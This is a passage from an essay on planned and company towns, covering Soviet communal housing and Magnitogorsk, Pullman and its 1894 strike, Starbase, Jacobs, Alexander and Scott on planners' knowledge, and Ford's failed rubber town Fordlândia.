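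Cost also doesn't explain why the discussion itself had to end, since drawings are cheap. In 1931 Lazar Kaganovich, one of Stalin's closest colleagues, announced that Soviet cities had been socialist ever since the October Revolution, which left nothing to discuss. In 1932 the Party closed down the independent architects' groups. Kopp attributes this to a new privileged class that had taken power, enjoyed maids, special shops and comfortable flats, and had no use for communal kitchens, though he admits that this remains to be proved. In Buchli's less conspiratorial account, the Party was filling up with officials from worker and peasant families, who thought socialism should bring them the domestic comforts their parents had lacked and saw the architects' bare cabins as a fad of the intelligentsia.

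If Buchli is right, popular taste influenced the housing programme through Party careers. There is little direct evidence of what ordinary people wanted. When OSA sent out a questionnaire on the new way of life in 1926, its journal printed five replies. Several asked for shared childcare, but people who answer questionnaires in an architecture magazine are hardly typical. The Central Committee cannot have learned much from the finished buildings either, because it condemned the communal schemes in the same year that the first tenants moved into Narkomfin and before students moved into Nikolaev's building.

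Cost is probably enough to explain why there were so few communal houses, though architects had to stop proposing them for political reasons. Dislike of communal living may have made that decision easier, but the surviving evidence of it concerns meals and separation from children. Residents who used the laundry and the makeshift nursery were content to share them.

### Magnitogorsk and the barracks

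The architects had their greatest hopes for Magnitogorsk, which the government was building beside a huge new steelworks in the Urals. Crawford observes that the planners in Moscow saw it more as an idea than a place, an empty site where they could try out the socialist city. The government announced a design competition in December 1929. In 1930 it also invited Ernst May, who had directed Frankfurt's public housing programme, to bring a team of architects and plan new industrial towns with standardised housing like Frankfurt's. Magnitogorsk became his best-known commission.

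But people were arriving faster than anyone could build. In June 1931 alone the city's population rose by 50,000, and many of the newcomers were peasants whom the state had driven off their land and deported as labourers. The first builders lived in tents and in holes dug in the ground. The works management then put up wooden barracks, 52 in 1929 for the first 6,700 workers and nearly 200 by the start of 1931. Barracks cost between an eighth and a tenth as much as masonry housing with plumbing and heating. They housed an estimated 80 to 85 per cent of the people in the new industrial towns of the period.

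A typical barracks had large rooms where 15 to 20 workers slept on two-tier wooden bunks. One resident remembered 80 to 100 people in a single building, with married couples living among the others behind hanging blankets. Sabsovich had wanted to abolish the private family room, but workers who married, produced well and took part in Party life had a chance of getting one as a reward, in a barracks divided into rooms of 12 to 15 square metres.

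On paper, the barracks had much in common with the communal house. People had almost no private space, and the canteen, club and kindergarten were often in barracks too. But the barracks lacked nearly everything that was supposed to make sharing attractive, such as hot water, trained staff, decent common rooms and the option of living some other way. The residents' misery counts against the reformers' assumption that a state with control over land, labour and building materials would use it to build what they drew. It would be unfair to count it against their theory, since nobody in Magnitogorsk had carried out their plan.

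The plants in these towns usually housed their workers, which made them company towns with the state as the company. The workforce at Uralmash, a machine-building works in Sverdlovsk, grew from a few people on the site in 1928 to 15,000 by the summer of 1931, not counting their families, and managers turned to prefabricated wooden houses to keep up. Magnitogorsk still relies heavily on its steelworks, so the whole city suffers when steel has a bad year.

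Most Soviet townspeople had to wait until Nikita Khrushchev's time for a flat of their own. From 1956 the state built huge numbers of standard blocks, usually four or five storeys high, from brick or concrete panels. The flats were cramped, but each had a kitchen and was meant for one family. Planners grouped the blocks into microdistricts, which Crawford defines as large residential areas with their own social services but no industry. This was roughly the compromise the Central Committee had described in 1930, with shared nurseries and schools and the evening meal eaten at home.

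Residents' opinions of these blocks are hard to separate from the condition of the buildings, which is often poor after sixty years. In 2017 Moscow asked residents of thousands of its older blocks whether they would exchange their flats for new ones so the city could demolish the buildings. Residents of most of the blocks voted yes, though the plan also drew large street protests. The vote reflected the appeal of a new flat at least as much as dislike of the old district.

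## The objection that benevolent control makes people dependent: Pullman

Critics of Pullman, Illinois, had a harder case to make than critics of the barracks at Magnitogorsk, because Pullman's houses were good. The Pullman Palace Car Company, which built and ran railway sleeping cars, began the town in 1880 on open land about ten miles from Chicago. The town's population grew from four in January 1881 to 8,203 in September 1884. After a ten-day visit, the economist Richard Ely asked in *Pullman* (1885) whether other employers ought to copy the town.

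Ely liked much of what he saw. Even the cheapest flats had running water and gas. The company kept the streets and lawns in perfect order and pumped the sewage onto a farm that grew vegetables at a profit. A five-roomed cottage rented for $17 a month, and Ely thought rents were about three-fifths of Chicago's. Seven people in a thousand died each year, against fifteen in the rest of Hyde Park, the township around Pullman, though, as at Bournville, part of the gap may reflect the residents' ages. The company found lighter jobs for disabled men and hung wallpaper free for tenants who bought it at the wholesale price. Some people who left angry came back because they missed the comforts. Ely thought the town was teaching its residents to want clean air and tidy homes, much as Robert Owen would have predicted, and that its founder, George Pullman, deserved high honour.

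The company and its sister firm owned all the land and buildings in Pullman. Their leases let them end a tenancy on ten days' notice without giving a reason, even if the tenant had paid in advance. The company employed three-quarters of the town's workers. Shops could open only in two company buildings, and the one church stood empty because no congregation could afford the rent. Hyde Park's clerk and treasurer were company officers.

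The town had no newspaper, and an official told Ely that the company would not allow one outside its influence. A Baptist minister who spoke up for an evicted family soon lost his congregation. The men believed that company informers were watching them, so Ely took his wife's boots to one shoemaker after another to have the buttons sewn on, and chatted while he waited. In ten days he found nobody who would criticise the town in print under his own name.

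### Ely's argument

Ely did not set out his case as a list, but it has roughly these steps:

1. The company owns every home, employs most of the workers and runs the public services.
2. It can therefore take away a resident's home, job or both, and residents can escape its power only by leaving.
3. People in that position do not complain openly or organise anything the company dislikes.
4. People who never run their own affairs do not learn to be citizens of a republic.
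5. Nobody can safely hold such power, because even a well-meaning owner will abuse it under pressure.
6. Good houses do not make up for these losses.

He concluded that Pullman was "benevolent, well wishing feudalism" and that Americans should not want more of it.

The company's power over homes and jobs is hard to dispute, because the leases and the payroll documented it. Ely also had evidence that the company discouraged people from organising. It had disapproved of a mutual insurance club that some of the men wanted to form, and of a charity for the poor, which might have given the impression that some residents of Pullman were poor.

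Ely had much less evidence about how the town affected people's characters. Hardly any residents had lived there for four years, and many stayed far less. One woman said that after two years she knew only three families who had been there when she came, and she called life in Pullman "camping out". Ely felt he was among "a dependent, servile people", but he also reported that residents thought it praiseworthy "to beat the company", which suggests they were not very servile.

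He didn't want to abolish Pullman either. He thought it could become something like a constitutional monarchy if workers elected committees to run it, as they did at the Social Palace, an industrialist's housing scheme at Guise in France.

### Lower wages and the same rents

The pressure that Ely had warned about came with the slump of 1893. Railways cancelled their orders, and by November the company had cut its workforce at Pullman from 5,816 to about 2,000. By April 1894 it had won back enough work to employ some 4,200 people, partly by bidding below cost. It also cut wages. President Grover Cleveland later appointed the United States Strike Commission to investigate the resulting dispute, and its report, *The Pullman Strike*, put the average wage cut at about 25 per cent. The company did not reduce its managers' salaries or the rents it charged.

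The sums below use Ely's figures to show roughly what this meant for a household. They are only illustrative, because his figures are ten years older than the wage cut. They assume 26 days' work a month and a 25 per cent cut. The $8 flat comes from the company's own account of its cheaper housing in 1894.

| Household | Monthly pay | Rent as a share of pay | Left after rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic on $2.75 a day, $17 cottage | $71.50, then $53.63 | 24%, then 32% | $54.50, then $36.63 |
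| Labourer on $1.30 a day, $17 cottage | $33.80, then $25.35 | 50%, then 67% | $16.80, then $8.35 |
| Labourer on $1.30 a day, $8 flat | $33.80, then $25.35 | 24%, then 32% | $25.80, then $17.35 |

The mechanic's pay falls by a quarter, but the money he has left after rent falls by a third. A labourer could hardly have afforded the cottage even in good times. In the flat, his rent takes the same share of his pay as the mechanic's does, but he has only $17.35 a month left to feed and clothe his family. Ely had found that men on the labourer's wage had "a hard struggle to live" even before the pay cut.

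*The Strike at Pullman*, a set of company statements by Pullman and Wickes from 1894, gives lower figures for the cut. Thomas Wickes, the second vice-president, put it at 19 per cent for shop workers overall, with nearly 23 per cent for skilled mechanics and 11.5 per cent for the rest. Labourers may have lost less than the table suggests. Many tenants also took in lodgers to help with the rent.

Short hours could do more harm than lower hourly rates, though. Wickes mentioned a worker called Coombs, whose hourly pay had fallen from 25 cents to just under 22. Coombs had worked little more than half the normal hours over the year and had earned $345.68. His rent and water came to $15.71 a month, or 55 per cent of his earnings for the year.

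The company said its landlord business had nothing to do with its factory. An ordinary landlord would also keep the rent the same when a tenant's employer cut his wages, but a landlord with empty houses would have to worry that tenants would go somewhere cheaper. The Commission found that Pullman's tenants stayed because they expected the company to favour them when work was short, so its power over jobs protected its rents from competition. The company told workers that the market fixed their pay, but it had set their rents to earn 6 per cent on its investment. When the Civic Federation of Chicago, a group of prominent citizens, suggested that competition should count in setting rents as well as wages, the company refused.

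On 11 May 1894 about 2,500 workers walked out. Many had recently joined the American Railway Union, which asked for arbitration. When the company said there was nothing to arbitrate, the union's members across the country began to boycott trains with Pullman cars. The boycott grew into a national railway strike, with riots in Chicago.

### Were the rents high?

The Commission reported that rents at Pullman were 20 to 25 per cent higher than in Chicago or the surrounding towns. Ely had put them at about 40 per cent lower than Chicago's. The two figures probably come from different comparisons.

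Ely compared Pullman's houses with city houses "all things considered", while the Commission left out "the aesthetic and sanitary features" and so did not count the sewers, paved streets and parks. If a brick house with good drains cost $28 a month in Chicago, and a wooden house of the same size without drains cost $14 in a nearby village, the $17 cottage at Pullman would be 39 per cent cheaper than the first and 21 per cent more expensive than the second. Ten years had also passed between the two comparisons, and rents elsewhere may have fallen in the slump. Ely's figure was itself a guess, since company officers were reluctant to give him numbers.

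The company accepted that rents were slightly lower in the neighbouring towns of Kensington and Roseland, where most houses were wooden and had no drains. The Commission seems unfair in giving Pullman's drains no value, since they probably prevented deaths. It was more convincing about the flower beds, which it said had "little money value to employees, especially when they lack bread". A family short of money might have preferred to give up the park for a lower rent, but the company let houses and park access only together.

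### George Pullman's defence

George Pullman denied ever being a paternalist. The company had built good houses to attract good mechanics, and it hoped that the surroundings would improve them and their children. It refused to sell any land because a single private lot might have let in a saloon. The houses earned only 3.82 per cent, short of the 6 per cent target. Nobody had to live in them, since only a third of the shop workers were tenants.

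This last figure is correct but misleading. Of the 3,284 shop workers in April 1894, 1,026 were tenants and another 1,135 lodged in the town, so about two-thirds lived in company buildings.

Pullman had a better case on wages. Even with the lower wages, the company lost about $52,000 on the work it took between August 1893 and May 1894, or nearly 4 per cent of what that work cost. At the old rates it would have lost far more or won fewer orders. The Commission, which could also be right, replied that the company had kept the works going mainly for its own sake, to stop the machinery rusting, keep competitors out and keep collecting rents.

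The company as a whole could afford to be more generous. The United States Strike Commission's *Pullman's Palace Car Company* shows that dividends rose from $2.52 million to $2.88 million in the year to July 1894. The wage bill fell from $7.2 million to $4.5 million, though layoffs and the strike account for part of that. In *Testimony before the U.S. Strike Commission*, Pullman agreed that the company had made money that year. He said that the size of the losses on car building had no bearing on his refusal to arbitrate, and that the matter was for the company to decide, not a third party.

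Wickes pointed out that workers had also struck at the company's repair shops in St. Louis and in Ludlow, Kentucky, where it had no model town. Those strikes came six weeks later, after union organisers had visited, so they are not independent evidence. But at Pullman itself, more than 1,100 shop workers lived outside the town and fewer than 800 stayed at work, so several hundred of the strikers must have lived outside it. The wage cut would probably have caused a strike whoever owned the houses, but the cut was more painful and the dispute more bitter because the company was also the landlord.

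### The 1898 ruling

The attorney general of Illinois then went to court to make the company show what right it had to own a town. Its 1867 charter allowed it to make railway cars and hold the land it needed for that business. The company argued that it had needed the houses because there were no more than 25 dwellings within two miles of the site in 1880, and skilled men would not have come without somewhere to live.

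The Illinois Supreme Court rejected the argument that the company needed to build the town to house its workers in 1898. It accepted that a firm at a remote mine or forest might have to house its workers, an exception that might have covered Fordlândia, Henry Ford's later rubber town in the Amazon. But Pullman was on a railway line a few miles from Chicago, and the judges thought private builders and shopkeepers would readily have built houses and opened shops there if the company had left them room. The court ruled that the company had exceeded its charter because it had built the town by choice.

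The judges also thought that such a town was bad public policy, even if its founders meant well. They believed that public authorities should control streets and schools, that land should keep changing hands rather than stay with a corporation that never dies, and that no single owner should decide how many shops a community could have. They considered a town owned entirely by one company "incompatible with the theory and spirit of our institutions". These objections did not depend on whether the rents were fair or the tenants were happy. The company had to give up the houses.

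During the strike, the Pullman company had insisted that renting houses and employing workers were "in no way tied together". To keep the town, its lawyers had to contradict this and argue that the works and the houses formed "a single, harmonious scheme", which was much closer to what George Pullman had said he was building.

### Would the town have lasted?

The Commission thought that all had gone well until June 1893, with good wages, no complaints about the rents, and a ban on buying land that "caused no disturbance". This is hard to reconcile with what Ely heard in 1884, unless people were grumbling in private, as he said they were. If residents are afraid to speak, a lack of complaints doesn't show that they are content.

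Pullman would probably have stayed quiet and prosperous for many more years without the slump. But this is a weak defence of the town, because orders for railway cars rise and fall, and a town meant to last has to survive bad years.

Selling the houses to residents would have ended the threat of ten days' notice and given people a reason to care about the place. The Commission thought the lack of "local attachments" had made matters worse. But in a one-company town, a mortgage can make a family more dependent on the employer than a lease does. Of the shop workers, 563 had bought homes, mostly in the surrounding district. By late August 1894, 461 of them, or about four in five, were back at work, compared with only about half of the other shop workers. The company may have preferred settled men, but owners were probably also the least able to afford to hold out or move away. George Pullman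 said that employees who had bought homes nearby needed their jobs to finish paying for them.

A second employer or a landlord independent of the company would have helped more, and Bournville had both. The United States Strike Commission's *Report from the Commission to Investigate the Chicago Strike* recommended a milder remedy, that employers consult their workers and give reasons for wage cuts. Reasons alone were not enough at Pullman, where the strike began two days after George Pullman explained the company's losses to a workers' committee and offered to show them the books.

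The strike also counts against Ely's fear that comfort would breed "underlings". The strikers gave up their wages and risked their homes. Many also had savings. In July 1893, 2,425 employees had an average of $240 each in the company's savings bank, more than a third of a typical year's pay. Pullman's workers were dependent because one firm could ruin them, but there is little sign that they had lost the will to resist it.

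Jane Addams, the Chicago social reformer, thought benevolence had done more damage to the benefactor than to his workers. Library of America (2022) traces the argument to a March 1896 speech comparing George Pullman to King Lear. She thought that after years of praise for his generosity, he could see the strike only as ingratitude. She acknowledged that the strikers had stayed sober and destroyed no property, virtues he had encouraged. But he had never given them practice in running things together. This is a more believable version of Ely's point about citizenship because it assumes only that people lacked experience, not that their characters had changed.

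### Starbase in 2026

Employers still dominate some towns. A recent example is Starbase, on the Gulf coast of Texas, where Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX builds and launches its largest rocket. SpaceX began buying property there in 2012 and put up housing for its staff. In May 2025 residents voted 212 to 6 to make the settlement a city, and Fortune reported that most of the voters worked for the company. Scientific American quotes a SpaceX manager as saying that becoming a city would help it build "the best community possible". Rumage, in *Inside Starbase, Elon Musk’s Controversial New City*, put the population at nearly 500 in January 2026 and described plans for more housing and shops.

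Pullman had no government of its own, and a company did the work of one. Starbase has a city commission with legal powers, which at least formally addresses much of the Illinois court's objection. But nearly all its voters are SpaceX employees or their relatives. According to IBTimes UK's *Musk's Space City in Texas Sparks Uproar as Residents Face Eviction Threats*, the first officials were also all current or former employees, but the City of Starbase's *City Commission* page now lists a commissioner, first appointed in January 2026, who works for a pharmaceutical company.

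The lopsided vote is poor evidence that residents are afraid of SpaceX. Most people who move to a launch site to build rockets approve of the launches, and an engineer who falls out with the company can probably find other work more easily than a Pullman labourer could in 1894. Starbase has not yet been through a downturn like that of 1893, which would test how SpaceX behaves as both landlord and employer.

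So far, most of the open conflict has been with the neighbours. Some of them have gained. The American Bazaar cites an estimate that SpaceX has created about 5,000 jobs in the area, and a charter-boat captain says launches bring him customers. But the new city can make rules for land that SpaceX doesn't own. *Elon Musk's SpaceX company town is reportedly notifying residents* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that within weeks of the vote, the city warned some owners that they might lose the right to keep using their property as they had under a zoning plan.

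By August 2026 Starbase wanted to annex more land. It had to check that it had enough landowners' signatures and hold two public hearings before a vote planned for September. A county commissioner told NPR that the county could do nothing to stop the annexation (*Elon Musk's Starbase wants to expand in south Texas*, 2026). In November a possible land deal between Texas and SpaceX raised fears for the public beach at Boca Chica, but the city said the beach was not for sale (Garcia, *Starbase says Boca Chica beach not part of potential land deal*, 2026).

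## The objection that planners lack local knowledge: Scott, Jacobs and Fordlândia

Richard Ely would have objected to Pullman even if its managers had understood their tenants perfectly, because he thought no company should have so much power over people. Other critics of designed settlements think planners can't understand residents well enough. People who live in a place know which path floods, which shopkeeper gives credit and which neighbour will mind a child, but they rarely write any of it down, so a planner working from maps, censuses and surveys misses most of it. If a town depends on this knowledge, even a kind and clever planner will leave out things the town needs.

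The economist Friedrich Hayek developed the general argument in the 1930s and 1940s, in a dispute with socialists who thought a planning board could run an economy at least as well as markets. *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (DeLong 1999) quotes his main point, that the knowledge an economy uses exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" in the minds of separate people. No board could collect it all, partly because much of it concerns what people want and how badly they want it. Hayek thought prices avoided this problem. If families will pay more for a large kitchen than for a balcony, builders find this out from what sells. A founder who owns every house in a town and sets the rents by formula, as George Pullman did, learns much less.

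### Jacobs's four conditions

Jane Jacobs, in *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* (1961), made a related argument about streets. Jacobs, a journalist in New York, thought that a lively district grows out of thousands of separate plans that no single person could draw up. She gave four conditions for it:

1. The district has at least two main uses, such as homes and offices, so that people go outdoors at different times of day.
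2. Most blocks are short, so that people have many corners to turn and many possible routes.
3. Buildings vary in age, and a good number are old, so that some owners can afford to charge low rents.
4. Enough people live and work close together.

Suppose a café needs 150 customers a day to cover its costs. A district of offices would bring it about 100, nearly all at lunchtime, and a district of flats about 80, nearly all in the evening. It would close in either district, but where homes and offices are mixed it would get about 180 and stay open late. Short blocks bring more people past the door, and a cheap old building reduces the number of customers the café needs. The customers also make the street safer. According to Salmagundi, Jacobs approved of bars partly because their late customers put "eyes on the street".

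Modernist planners broke most of these rules on purpose, with their separate sectors, superblocks and all-new buildings. But Jacobs's conditions are general rules too, and a planner who had never visited the site could follow three of them. The exception is the third, because a town built on empty land will have no old buildings for decades, whoever designs it. Jacobs was also writing about big cities, so a quiet lane in Bournville isn't evidence against her argument. In DeLong's summary, governments cannot plan this kind of variety itself, but they can plan *for* it by providing streets and services and leaving the uses open. Tanzania's Sites and Services programme did roughly this when it marked out plots and let people build their own houses.

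### Why a city is not a tree

In *A City is Not a Tree* (1965), the architect Christopher Alexander tried to identify exactly what planners leave out. He had noticed that at one corner in Berkeley, California, people waiting for the traffic light read the newspapers on a rack outside the drugstore, and some bought one. The light, the pavement and the rack worked together, and a planner who treats traffic and shops separately will miss that connection.

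Alexander calls a set of groups a tree if any two of them are either completely separate or one lies wholly inside the other, as on an army's organisation chart. A neighbourhood might have a school, a playground, a café and a bus stop. The planner puts the school and playground in a children's zone and the café and bus stop in a small centre. These two groups and the whole neighbourhood form a tree. Then parents start waiting in the café while their children play. The playground now belongs to two groups, one with the school and one with the café, and neither contains the other. Alexander calls this structure a semilattice, in which groups may overlap as long as the part they share is also a recognisable unit, as the playground is.

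The difference grows quickly with the number of places. In a tree, each new group has to join at least two pieces that were separate before, so four places can form at most three groups, and 20 places at most 19. If groups may overlap, each place can be in or out of any group, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations for four places, or 11 after leaving out the empty group and the four single places. The same calculation for 20 places gives 1,048,555.

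Most of those million groups would be meaningless, and Alexander admits that overlap alone is no virtue, since the contents of a garbage can overlap too. His best evidence comes from Middlesbrough, an English city of 200,000 that the sociologist Ruth Glass proposed to divide into 29 neighbourhoods. Glass checked whether the schools, clubs, post offices and grocers in a neighbourhood all drew their users from the same area. They drew them from different, overlapping areas, so any single boundary would have cut across some of them.

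Alexander looked at nine planned cities and schemes, from Greenbelt in Maryland to Brasília, and found that each was organized as a tree, a structure in which groups can nest inside one another but not otherwise overlap. He thought planners designed this way because people cannot picture overlapping groups all at once and so simplify them into separate ones, not because the planners lacked facts. If he is right, a planner who has lived in a district all her life may still design a tree, and hiring local planners would solve only part of the problem.

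Alexander's mathematics is weaker than it looks. Harary and Rockey (1976), in *A city is not a semilattice either*, agree that a city is not a tree, but they point out that Alexander judged planned cities by their layout and Cambridge partly by where people drank coffee. A planned city might also show plenty of overlap if someone mapped its coffee drinkers. They then drew the walking routes of Christianopolis, a rigidly geometrical ideal city from 1619, and got a semilattice. Alexander's illustration also breaks his rule, because it contains the groups 123 and 234 but not 23, the part they share. These objections don't affect the finding from Middlesbrough, which doesn't depend on the mathematics.

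### Scott's four ingredients of disaster

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the Yale political scientist James Scott explains why some badly informed plans merely disappoint people while others kill them, which neither Jacobs nor Alexander does. Scott attributes the difference to how much power the planners have. He starts with the difficulty governments have in finding out about the people they rule. Peasants once had no fixed surnames, villages had their own measures, and rights to land followed local custom. Officials gradually replaced these with standard names, units and registers. Scott calls the result legibility, meaning that people and places are in a form that a distant authority can record and manage.

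Legibility can save lives. In an essay for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2010), Scott describes a road between Durham and Guilford, Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and several nearby towns have their own Durham Road. The local names suit residents, but someone bleeding after a car crash needs the ambulance to come to the right road, and the state's name, Route 77, is unambiguous.

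Scott thinks the worst disasters need four conditions at once. The first is administrative simplification, which lets a state reorganise people on a large scale. The second is high modernism, his name for overconfidence that society can be redesigned from above on scientific principles. He says high modernists often judged a farm or village by whether it looked orderly. The third is a state willing and able to force the design on people. The fourth is a society too weak to resist, typically after war, revolution or economic collapse, or under colonial rule.

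Scott uses the example of a work-to-rule strike to explain why the plans fail. Workers who do exactly what the rulebook requires, and nothing more, can bring a factory almost to a halt, because production depends on tricks and adjustments that nobody wrote down. Scott calls this practical know-how by the Greek word mētis. A village plan is also a kind of rulebook, and it fails if the planner ignores or suppresses the informal habits that make villages work.

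One of his main cases is Tanzania, where the government moved five million farmers and their families into new villages between 1973 and 1976, hoping to supply them with schools, hospitals and clean water. But many farmers got poor soil or lived too far from their fields to protect the crops, and crowding helped spread cholera. Sites and Services ran in Tanzania in the same decade and did much better. Its planners also simplified, with regular plots and standard pipes, but they did not tell anyone how to farm or force anyone to move in. The comparison is rough, since one scheme was urban and the other rural, but it suggests that simplification is most dangerous when officials apply it to something residents understand better than they do and residents can't refuse.

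### Did Scott choose the failures?

Scott's book opens with German foresters who, from the late eighteenth century, replaced mixed woodland with rows of spruce or pine, which were easy to count and cut. The soil eventually deteriorated, and pests and storms did great damage. DeLong, an economist, admires the book but asks why Scott did not begin with English farmers of a century or so earlier, whose systematic experiments greatly improved their methods. A collection of disasters, like a dozen notorious towns, cannot show how often planning fails. To save space, Scott also cut a chapter on the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American regional development scheme, which would have been a useful test of his theory in a democracy.

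Scott calls simplification vital to people's welfare and freedom, and does not claim that it usually fails. He credits it with making public health measures possible. He also thinks that high modernists have sometimes achieved useful reforms where they had to bargain with organised citizens. Sanitation and vaccination fit this account well. A vaccine works in much the same way in a miner as in a clerk, so a health officer with a list of names and addresses can do a lot of good while knowing very little about how people live, though the officer would need to know more to plan their meals.

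Whether a plan seems successful can also depend on when it is judged. The German forests gave steady yields at low cost for nearly a century, and anyone assessing them after fifty years would have recommended them.

DeLong also complains that Scott repeats Hayek's argument but refuses to side with him. Scott says that large companies flatten local differences as much as states do, though for a company "simplification must pay". DeLong thinks Scott hasn't shown this, because a firm that ignores its workers' know-how should lose business to one that uses it. Farrell (2007), in *DeLong, Scott and Hayek*, replies that Scott has real reasons for disagreeing with Hayek but should have developed them further. In a passage that Cato Unbound reprinted, Farrell argued that global markets rely on standard grades of product, which leave out much of what local producers know. Fordlândia is relevant to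 this dispute because its planners worked for a private company.

### Fordlândia and the riot of 1930

In 1927 the car manufacturer Henry Ford obtained about 2.5 million acres of forest on the Tapajós, a tributary of the Amazon. Cars needed rubber, and most of it came from Asia. The Henry Ford museum's *Ford Rubber Plantations in Brazil* reports that Britain had been trying since 1922 to keep the price high. Ford also wanted to show Brazilians how to live. The American Scholar's *Jungle Bungle* reports that he planned for 25,000 workers and 100,000 residents. The company began building Fordlândia in 1928.

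Recent accounts of the town draw heavily on Greg Grandin's history *Fordlandia* (2009). Scott reviewed the book in the London Review of Books and found much in it that fitted his theory. Ford's first manager reported that it was hard to make the place "look as a Ford plant should". The company built workers' barracks on a grid of streets and gave many of the buildings metal roofs. One employee remembered the houses as "galvanized iron bake ovens".

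Unmarried workers had to eat in the company's dining hall, and the company deducted the price of the meal from their pay even if they ate elsewhere. Ford ordered that they be served oatmeal, wholewheat bread, unpolished rice and tinned peaches from Michigan. According to the Latin America Bureau's *Part 6*, there was no fish or manioc flour. Inspectors killed stray dogs and visited homes to check that families stored food properly, hung their washing on lines, kept the latrine clean and used the company's toilet paper. Ford, a teetotaller, had his managers campaign against alcohol and brothels.

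Work was just as strictly organised. Cabinet (2002) describes 11-hour shifts and time clocks. A whistle on the water tower could be heard seven miles away. Some workers had to make a long detour to clock in before going to the fields.

Ford's managers thought they were being generous, and in some ways they were. They paid in cash, so the company did not tie workers to the plantation by debt, as the "quasi-feudal" plantations nearby did, though workers had to work off the cost of their journey. The Henry Ford's *Fordlandia Time Clock, Destroyed in the Riot of December 1930* calls the wages good, while Becker (2010), in *Fordlandia*, a review of Grandin's book, calls the workers underpaid. Still, the local alternative was not a free and equal community. In the Cato Unbound exchange, DeLong warned that where a central government cannot see what is going on, local landlords may bully people as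 they please.

On 22 December 1930 the dining hall stopped using waiters, and the men had to queue for their food in the heat. Someone shouted, "We are not dogs." A worker handed his badge to the American payroll officer, who laughed at him. The men smashed the hall, then the power house, the sawmill, the garage and the time clocks, and burned the company's records. Most of the Americans escaped on a boat, and nobody died. Soldiers arrived by seaplane to restore order.

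A delegation of workers met the soldiers with a list of grievances, most of them about "the right of free movement". Many of these men had worked on railways, on the river docks or on the Panama Canal, and were used to leaving a job when they wanted. A man with a fishing line, a rifle and a patch of manioc could feed himself and take paid work only when he needed cash for salt or kerosene. The political theorist Jacob Levy, in a letter to Cato Unbound, recalls Adam Smith's warning that people are not chess pieces, because each has "a principle of motion of its own". Workers kept leaving Fordlândia, and the company never solved its recruitment problem.

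Fordlândia's planners had a simplified design, great confidence and some power to coerce, but the workers could resist and leave, so the town lacked the last of Scott's conditions for disaster. This helps explain why it became an expensive failure rather than a famine, although many workers died of disease.

### Ignorance and coercion

It is tempting to put all these troubles down to ignorance of the Amazon, but several had a different cause.

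| Problem | What managers failed to understand | What they imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Hot buildings | Thatched roofs and earth floors stay cooler | Company housing and a company dining hall |
| Unpopular meals | What the men liked to eat and how much they would mind | Pay deductions, eaten or not |
| Drink and brothels | Very little | A ban |
| Pills and health checks | Perhaps how much the men would resent them | Compulsory treatment |
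| Diseased trees | Why rubber grew scattered in the wild | Nothing that affected the result |

The hot roofs at Fordlândia resulted from ignorance, and any local builder could have prevented them. But Ford's managers banned alcohol because they knew the men wanted it. More information would not have changed their minds, since they disagreed with the workers about how a person ought to live.

Ely's worry about power and Hayek's worry about knowledge are connected, because a planner who can make people comply has less chance of finding out what they think. The meals at Fordlândia involved both problems. If the men had been free to keep their money and eat elsewhere, the managers would have seen a half-empty dining hall within a week and known that something was wrong with it. Because the company charged everyone anyway, it didn't get this warning before the men rioted.

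The medical rules are harder to condemn. Doctors vaccinated the workers and tested them for sexually transmitted diseases, and the company handed out anti-malarial pills as the men clocked off. The men hated the pills because of their side effects, but malaria was a serious danger, and a pill can work whether or not people like it. The company's mistake was to treat oatmeal the same way, when a diet has to suit the people eating it.

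The village for American managers was as foreign to the Amazon as the dining hall, but it worked moderately well. It had lawns, porches, a swimming pool, a golf course, a cinema and an ice-cream parlour. Brazilians joked that after two years the Americans had learned only enough Portuguese to order two beers. The planners knew what the residents liked because they came from the same towns. It probably also helped that many managers who disliked the place soon found ways to go back to Michigan. Planners can evidently bring a way of life to a strange place if the residents already live that way.

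### Why the rubber trees died

The rubber tree, *Hevea brasiliensis*, is native to the Amazon, so Ford's engineers assumed it would be easy to grow there. In the forest it grows among many other species. Insects and fungi that live on rubber trees have to cross a lot of other vegetation to reach the next one, so an outbreak on one tree tends to stay small. Ford's men cleared the forest and planted rubber trees in rows, which removed the vegetation that had separated them.

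Planters in Asia had succeeded with the same method because they were growing the rubber tree outside its native range. When Henry Wickham, an Englishman, took some 70,000 seeds out of Brazil in 1876, most of the tree's pests and diseases stayed behind. The most dangerous of these is South American leaf blight, which is caused by a fungus. *Erasing the Past*, a 2014 paper on the fungus, still described Southeast Asia as free of it.

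By 1936 Fordlândia had 700,000 rubber trees. As they grew, their crowns touched, and diseases could spread from tree to tree. Caterpillars, mites and other pests also attacked them, and after expensive fumigation the company resorted to having workers pick the pests off by hand.

The company then called in James Weir, a specialist who had worked for the tyre company Goodyear in Sumatra. The most resistant trees gave the least latex, so he recommended grafting shoots from better trees onto proven roots. When the crowns began to fail, the growers tried a triple graft, with one tree for the roots, a second for the trunk that produced the latex and a third for the leaves. This was possible, but it took far too much labour per tree to be profitable. The leaves were only partly resistant, and because the grafted trees were genetically identical, any disease that could attack one could attack them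 all. Weir gave up and left.

### Would contented workers have changed the result?

Happier workers would probably not have done much to save Fordlândia's rubber business. Becker notes that the company controlled its workforce better after the riot, and the trees still died. Fordlândia would have been a better place to live, and its workers would have stayed longer and learned more. They might also have helped the company plant more trees, but the blight would have killed those too. Exenberger (2009), in *No Idea of Sustainability?*, observes that writers on Fordlândia have moved from social to environmental explanations over the decades. This seems right for the failure of the rubber business, though the riot needs a social explanation.

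Firestone, an American tyre company, started a plantation in Liberia at about the same time as Ford's, and it did well almost at once. In 1940 it shipped 7,000 tons of rubber, while Ford was still struggling to produce 1,000. Liberia was outside the range of the blight. The two companies differed in other ways, but differences in what their workers ate are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Better knowledge could have saved Ford a lot of money. Brazilians had already tried and failed to grow rubber on plantations, and tappers worked with scattered wild trees for good reason. Metz, in *Fordlandia by Greg Grandin (2010)*, says that Ford deliberately did without botanists and agronomists, which Scott calls "wilful ignorance". Ford had not ignored all expert opinion, but the opinion he heeded was a worse guide than the tappers' practice. According to *Henry Ford's Amazonian Suburbia*, Carl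 LaRue, a botanist at the University of Michigan, had written a government report that rated land near the mouth of the Tapajós highly.

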